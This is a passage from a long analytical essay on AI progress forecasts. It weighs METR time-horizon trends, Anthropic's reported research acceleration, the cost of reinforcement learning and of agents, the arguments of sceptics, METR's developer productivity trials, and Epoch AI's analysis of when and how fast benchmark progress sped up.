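| 89 days | trend since 2024 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

All three doubling times come from reasonable readings of METR's data, but the dates they give for 50% success span 19 months. Requiring 80% success adds another 10 to 24 months.

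The starting point matters much less. If METR had measured Opus 4.5 at half its reported horizon, every date would be one doubling time later, which is three months on the fastest trend and seven on the slowest. In March 2026 METR corrected its recent values downwards by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the date by a month on the fastest trend and a little over two on the slowest.

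Later measurements don't settle which trend line is right. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 89-day trend predicts a horizon of 9.4 hours, and METR estimated 12. But Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the difference is well within the margin of error, and that at 80% success the model was on trend or slightly below it. By April the best estimate was about 17 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

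### Whether longer tasks lead to automated research

Todd likes METR's measure because its tasks resemble the coding and research work that a feedback loop would need. He also checks revenue, which he considers the hardest measure to game because customers have to pay. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

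These numbers are weaker evidence of acceleration than they look. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Because Anthropic started smaller but grew faster, the growth rate of their combined revenue would rise every year even if neither company sped up. Todd himself makes this point, and says the test is whether Anthropic can keep its pace now that it has caught up.

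Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had already argued in May 2025 that METR's study of task length provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Good test scores had misled people before. By 2018 language models beat humans on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Companies have since started paying for coding agents on a large scale, which makes the comparison with 2018 less apt for software, though it is still relevant to work that can't be checked automatically.

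The task length required for an automated coder is the hardest number to justify. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years, but in April 2026 he cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based that change on judgement rather than measurement. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is nearly 11 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. At a constant four months per doubling, reaching one year would take until autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, so his forecast depends on doubling times getting shorter as AI improves.

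Many forecasters expect the doublings to get shorter. As Todd explains their reasoning, an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to apply the same skills over several months, so each doubling should be easier than the last. One reader replied that human careers don't work that way, since a junior developer who can deliver a major feature with little supervision isn't necessarily ready to direct a project of a million lines of code. This seems a good objection to the idea that planning skill simply carries over, but it doesn't address the other reason to expect shorter doublings, which is that AI will help build its successors.

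In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagreed about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, and their different answers led to vastly different dates. The three now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. This method avoids having to choose a task length, but it requires a reliable estimate of how much AI is helping now.

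### Code, surveys and the work Claude leads

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI is already helping. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028.

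Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, estimates the effect on research output. As an illustration, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, a standard economic formula implies that research output rises with the square root of the amount of code. The formula assumes that more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of the other. Eight times the code would then give 2.8 times the research. In all of Kwa's models, research output more than doubles.

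The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Agents may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa warns that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding had let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. In that situation, the volume of code can rise a great deal while research benefits much less.

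Anthropic has also tried to measure who does the work. It divided model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude was doing. Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. According to the dashboard published by Globaia, the share of work that Claude leads rose as follows:

| Month in 2026 | Share that Claude leads |
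|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

Claude produced the ratings, which matched a staff member's exactly 59% of the time. Two staff members matched each other only 35% of the time, so Claude is at least a fairly consistent judge. A straight line through the first and last months rises five percentage points a month and reaches 100% in November 2027. In a similar extrapolation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

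Extrapolating in a straight line is risky here because the remaining tasks are probably harder than the first quarter of them. Epoch AI judges that writing code and launching training runs at frontier laboratories are already mostly led by AI, but that people still choose what to work on, divide up the computing power and decide what to release. As of August 2026, Claude had fully automated none of Anthropic's 378 kinds of task.

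Employees' own estimates are higher. In February 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, the average estimate was four times. In October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive.

There is good reason not to take these figures literally. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning which of their tasks they could use AI on. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

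METR has since found the experiment hard to repeat. Its February update (METR, 2026) reports that developers had become reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its benefit. The newer experiments therefore probably understate AI's benefit, while self-reports probably overstate it.

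### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a correct figure for productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Todd thinks that the true gain in early 2026 was nearer 1.6-fold than fourfold, and that this would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. A simple formula reproduces his figure:

speed of progress = (labour productivity)^0.39.

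The exponent here comes from fitting Todd's two numbers, so the other rows of the table are only illustrative:

| Researchers' productivity | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 2.6 times |

The third row is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. On these numbers, AI could transform how researchers work while barely changing the company's rate of progress. Todd therefore doubted, in the spring of 2026, that a feedback loop explained Mythos, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. He thought it more likely that Mythos was a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run. Ramez Naam, a critic of the idea that an intelligence explosion has begun, converted Anthropic's scores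 to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models, and found that it was roughly on trend for the whole field.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In May 2026 METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this partly on a survey of its staff. METR accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. The survey was small and loosely worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate greatly well before AI could do all of it.

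In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

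The clearest evidence is that Anthropic's models began improving faster. They gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the ECI before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the only change was a single jump at Mythos. Including the unreleased models makes that harder to argue. When METR added models from other companies, the ratio fell to 1.4, so part of the measured acceleration may be Anthropic catching up after a slow start. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

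Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually low. METR also dismissed the twelvefold figure from the October polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered quickly and informally on Slack and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

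METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which weakens one of Todd's two preferred explanations. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but that estimate is much less certain than the change of slope. Human researchers may also have had a good run of ideas, for example, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The timing supports this, because as late as February 2026 staff reported only a twofold gain from Opus 4.6, which would speed up progress by just 1.3 times on the formula above.

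Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. One way to get that number is to raise the overall factor of 2 to the power 0.8. According to the table above, a speed-up of that size would require researchers to be about four times as productive, a third of what they claimed in October, so the estimate doesn't depend on believing the polls. It was still a surprise, because three months earlier even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a pace by November 2026. All of its authors now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

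Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports McCandlish's defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its work and had little reason to flatter Anthropic. It said that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers still have to trust the judgement of a small team whose members disagreed with each other.

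If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, that confirms that AI can speed up AI research, but not that each speed-up will lead to a bigger one. If the doubling was a one-time gain from better tools, 2027 would bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If progress feeds on itself, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. The newsletter *Scheme* observed that a one-time gain and a self-reinforcing one fit METR's data equally well. One year of data since the slope changed is too little to show whether the new trend line is bending upwards.

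METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment. Claude currently works mostly as an assistant and cannot make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. As long as that holds, the pace of progress depends partly on how quickly Anthropic's researchers can choose experiments and judge the results. The researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" in Claude's more autonomous work.

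## The case that the gains were narrow, costly or temporary

Sceptics of short timelines mostly accept that test scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025. Some think the methods behind the rise are becoming too expensive to push much further. Others think the gains are largely confined to tasks that a program can grade. A third group thinks that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. Each argument implies a different kind of delay, and some evidence since 2025 counts against each.

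### What more reinforcement learning costs

Reasoning models improved because laboratories used more compute for reinforcement learning and because the models wrote longer answers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale up. Models could still write longer answers, but developers pay for those every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training once.

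His main figures come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Each shows scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as compute rises by a factor of about 100. Spending the extra compute on longer answers raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Spending it on reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore delivered about half as much, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

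increase in reinforcement learning = (equivalent increase in answer length)².

Making answers 100 times longer improves performance as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and making them three times longer improves it roughly as much as a tenfold increase. o3 fits this rule, since it had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

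Reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because laboratories had started with so little of it. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same improvement as tripling the length of every answer. If answering users costs an illustrative $300 million a year, tripling the length would add $600 million a year.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Added cost of this step | Total training cost |
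|---|---|---|
| 1% | | $101 million |
| 10% | $9 million | $110 million |
| 100% | $90 million | $200 million |
| 1,000% | $900 million | $1.1 billion |
| 10,000% | $9 billion | $10.1 billion |

The steps to 10% and 100% cost far less than the longer answers they replace. The step to 1,000% takes 18 months to pay for itself, by which time a newer model has probably been released, and the step to 10,000% takes 15 years. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached 100%, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

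The table also shows a limit to his argument. A company with ten times as many users would recover the $900 million in about two months, so companies can afford more reinforcement learning as their revenue grows. But each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in training compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing every GPU with five new data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

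### The hourly price of an agent

Longer answers also have a cost problem. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what agents cost per hour of human work. He divided the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a person. This hourly cost stays the same if the agent's total cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. The data come from a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows with its budget.

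| | Length of task | Price per human hour | Price of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

A model can cost much more near the limit of its abilities than at the task length that suits it best. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at that length and $13 an hour where its performance began to level off. For GPT-5, a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much as an engineer and failed half the time.

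Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but it may be weaker than that. METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, so the estimates could be several times too high. The chart also covers only a handful of models, and he compared their costs with their time horizons, not with their release dates. Even so, a model may become able to do tasks of a new length well before it makes financial sense to use it for them.

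### How fast the price falls

How long the wait lasts depends on how quickly the same capability becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In its example, an AI first manages to build the web interface for a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job costs $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

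On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach that score in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Such costs fall partly because developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with more efficient software.

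*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches the same range, 5 to 10 times a year, from a much larger set of benchmark prices. Like Ord, it also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. These findings are compatible because matching last year's best performance can become much cheaper even as the price of this year's best rises.

A simple formula turns the disagreement into a delay. If an agent first costs k times what buyers will pay and its price falls by a factor of c each year, then

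wait in years = ln k / ln c.

o3 at $350 an hour was about three times too expensive to match the engineer, which means a wait of six to eight months. An agent that starts at ten times the human price takes 12 to 17 months to become competitive, and one that starts at a hundred times takes two to three years. So the cost argument adds months or a few years to a forecast based on METR's trend, unless starting prices keep climbing or the fall in prices slows down.

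Epoch AI gives reasons to worry about a slowdown. A model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, however well trained. Small models trained on the outputs of large ones also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in use, which would make measured prices fall faster than real ones. Computing power could also run short, and Epoch AI has warned that demand from agents could push up the price of the best models, leaving everyday users with smaller ones. But supply is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

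The 10,000-fold figure is uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Epoch AI adds that a better algorithm can change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scales, each tenfold increase in compute improved results more than twice as much with a newer method as with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If o1's successors gained as much, reinforcement learning would scale about as well as longer answers do, and the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

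Ord's prediction has not held up especially well. The top ECI score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 by September 2026. METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025, the month of Ord's essay, and doubts that faster growth in training compute explains it. Ord's claim was about compute, so he may have been right that brute-force scaling was nearly over but wrong to expect progress to depend on it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord doesn't treat the issue as settled either. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years.

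### Work that no program can mark

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, gave a clear account of why progress might be narrow. In *Verifiability*, an essay from November 2025, he argued that trained networks automate tasks whose results people can verify, even when nobody can specify the steps as traditional software requires. Training by practice works well when a model can start a task afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Fixing a bug with a good set of tests meets all three conditions, but choosing whom to hire doesn't meet any of them, because the result takes years to appear and nobody can rerun the decision.

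A month earlier, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Karpathy had criticised the training method even where it works. He compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw", because it judges every step of a long answer by a single mark at the end. He also said that agents couldn't learn on the job as an employee does, and he expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks handle cases close to their training data but fail unpredictably outside it, and that larger networks would not fix this. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he said it had the same faults. On this view, more training on mathematics and code makes more cases familiar but doesn't teach a model to handle unfamiliar ones.

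Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models are the wrong design. His alternative, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a system that learns to predict what will happen in the world, including the consequences of its own actions, and uses those predictions to plan. In talks in 2023 he also gave a mathematical argument against language models. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

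(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Reasoning models have since made this argument hard to defend in its simple form, because they write tens of thousands of tokens and do better on hard problems than models that answer directly. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning has trained models to detect mistakes and try again. LeCun's case for planning with a model of the world doesn't depend on the formula and remains unresolved.

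Marcus's "wall" was also a poor forecast of test scores, which kept rising for years after he announced it. In partial defence, he pointed out in July 2025 that models such as o3 and Grok 4 got some of their best results by writing and running ordinary code, which is close to the mixture of neural networks and symbols he had recommended. Karpathy had found agents disappointing, but within months, in January 2026, he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand, with some autocomplete, to leaving about 80% of it to agents. That is a large change, but it happened in programming, where his own theory predicts the fastest progress.

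Tests marked by people are a better check on the narrowness argument. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and human judges compare the results with paid professional work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Better software around the models accounts for some of the rise, but a sixfold improvement in this kind of work is hard to explain if progress is confined to tasks that can be marked automatically.

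Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. The College Fix reports that researchers at Berkeley tested agents on more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, and every agent, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

If the gains were narrow, that would delay some forecast milestones more than others. An automated coder mostly needs skills that developers can train with automatic checks, so its date would change little. AGI also requires judgement in fields where feedback is slow or disputed, so its delay could be long. Automating AI research falls in between, because it combines checkable engineering with choices about which experiments are worth running.

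### Why capable AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep improving quickly, but argue that this would not by itself transform the economy. They distinguish between developing new methods, building products on them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. A better model speeds up the first stage, but firms still have to turn it into reliable products, change how employees work, and satisfy customers and regulators. They expect the full effects to take decades.

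Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors. The number of people who have used AI can also overstate how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

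One weakness of the comparison is that a language model doesn't need a new building. An agent that can operate existing software can fit into an existing job much more easily than an electric motor could fit into a steam-driven factory. On Benjamin Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which suggests that some customers are adopting quickly. Neither point shows how long hospitals, courts or governments will take to adopt the technology.

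### METR's trial of experienced developers

Software is a useful test case because programmers had early access to AI and many wanted to use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised METR trial in which AI slowed developers down. Sixteen developers, paid $150 an hour, completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. They knew these projects well, with an average of five years' experience and 1,500 contributions each.

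Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported their time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI to split work into smaller pieces or produce more code could not by itself improve the result.

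The next table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

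The measured slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the effect may have been small. The simple difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects so well that AI could save them little time. The projects were large and complicated, and required much knowledge that was not written down. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code. Waiting for output took only about 4% of the total time.

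In early tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core function right but left out documentation, broke style rules or skipped important tests. A benchmark that checks only the function would pass work that a maintainer would send back. These developers had adopted the tools and still gained nothing, so the result fits the narrowness argument at least as well as the diffusion argument. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could help much more.

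### What changed in the follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR estimates that AI cut completion time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. At that rate, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 82 minutes with it, compared with 119 in the first experiment. For the new developers, who worked on a wider range of projects, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

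Both intervals include zero effect, but developers' reluctance to work without AI probably makes the estimates too low. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

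METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material acceleration, while METR's post on the experiment calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of that acceleration. The numbers better support the post's more cautious wording. Still, the 19% slowdown no longer reasonably describes how current tools affect experienced developers.

Time savings can also overstate how much more value people produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, AI may save someone a day's work on a dashboard that the project barely needed. The survey relied on volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Seven people claimed at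 least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

This evidence only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict that people who get new tools without reorganising their work will lose some of the benefit, which fits the gap between speed and value. But the returning developers appear to have gone from slower to faster on their own projects within about a year, which suggests that the models' capability had been a bottleneck for them. Slow diffusion is more convincing as a forecast for hospitals or law courts than for software companies, and it is least convincing for AI laboratories, which can use a new model internally before anyone else can. A forecaster could therefore accept that the economy will take decades to adapt and still expect automated AI research within a few years.

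## Whether the speed-up was real, general and lasting

Anyone who forecasts automated AI research within a few years assumes that progress was faster in 2024 and 2025 than before, that the faster pace extends to most of what researchers do, and that it will continue. Data from Epoch AI and METR show fairly well that progress sped up, but the evidence that the speed-up is general or lasting is weaker.

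### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a record, then fitted two straight lines that met on a single date. It tried 5,000 dates, and the lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

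Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used two standard criteria that penalise each extra parameter. These favoured two lines by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1, which is decent evidence, but it comes from only 17 data points. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. It is therefore fairly certain that progress sped up, but much less certain that its rate nearly doubled.

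April 2024 is surprisingly early for the speed-up to begin, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models only that September. This may be partly due to the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. If scores did jump in September, the steeper line would have to start months earlier. But non-reasoning models had also started to improve faster. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the highest score among them rose only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose ten points by February 2025, or about 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so the slow year may be partly measurement error. If it isn't, reasoning explains only some of the speed-up.

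### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch AI's April 2026 study used a harder test, fitting eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
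| Piecewise line | One line, or two if the data favour a break |
| Log-augmented line | A slope that steepens, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | A slope that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | A gain proportional to some power of time above one |
| Exponential | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite on a definite date |

On METR's metric, a straight line means a constant doubling time, because the horizon is already a logarithm.

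A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curve and comparing again, until the end of the series. The main measure, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the root-mean-square error over the next six months. This is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points average 2, but their root-mean-square error is 2.4.

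The reasoning split performed best on every metric except WeirdML. Epoch AI got broadly the same result with four ways of selecting the data. One filled in a value for every day between releases, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise appear to be improving faster. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve performed best. On each metric, several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore strong evidence against a single straight line, but it doesn't establish a growth rate.

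Epoch AI's analysis also can't show which change mattered most, because within the same few months laboratories began using more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computing power per answer. The fit that gave reasoning models their own line had an advantage over the smoother curves, because Epoch AI already knew that those models had done well when it separated them.

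### A higher starting point or a steeper climb

The reasoning split allows both a jump in level and a change in slope, which affect forecasts very differently. If the best model scores 130 and the record has been rising by 6 points a year, a new method could add 5 points at once and leave the slope unchanged, or add nothing at first and raise the slope to 14 points a year.

| Years after the change | Old trend | Jump of 5 points | Slope of 14 a year |
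|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 135 | 130 |
| 1 | 136 | 141 | 144 |
| 2 | 142 | 147 | 158 |
| 3 | 148 | 153 | 172 |

The jump brings every later milestone forward by the same ten months, the time the old trend needs to gain 5 points. The steeper slope brings milestones forward by more the further away they are, so a score of 142 arrives about 14 months early and a score of 160 nearly three years early. Both cases give the same score after seven and a half months, so scores from around then could not be used to tell them apart.

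The real data show both a jump and a steeper slope. In Epoch AI's fit, the line for reasoning models begins on 12 September 2024 at 137.3, nearly five points above the line for other models. It then rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. The jump alone would have put the record in June 2026 at about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the slope must have changed too.

Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the line for other models ends in February 2025. This weakens the comparison, because it is partly between two periods, and nobody knows how far laboratories would have got by 2026 without reasoning models.

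### Where the speed-up is missing

Scores on WeirdML, a programming test marked by computer, kept rising at a steady rate, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML allows only a few attempts and no external tools, whereas companies have concentrated on training agents that can run code, look things up and try again many times. Epoch AI suggests that this is why progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate. If so, automatic marking, which WeirdML has, isn't enough to produce faster gains.

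Epoch AI may also have found no speed-up on WeirdML because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Its earliest forecast used data up to January 2025, after OpenAI had released o1. Epoch AI therefore never tested whether a curve fitted only to older models could predict the newer ones, which is where a straight line would have been most likely to fail.

The three metrics that sped up all focus on mathematics and programming, which laboratories targeted and which are easy to check automatically. The metrics are also not fully independent, because the ECI itself leans towards mathematics. They therefore don't separately confirm that AI in general sped up.

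METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, a lag of about two years at four months per doubling. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

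Researchers know least about work that requires judgement. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how good the models are now, but not whether they have been improving faster, because that would require comparable scores from before 2024. The Remote Labor Index, on which human judges recorded a sixfold improvement, began only in October 2025.

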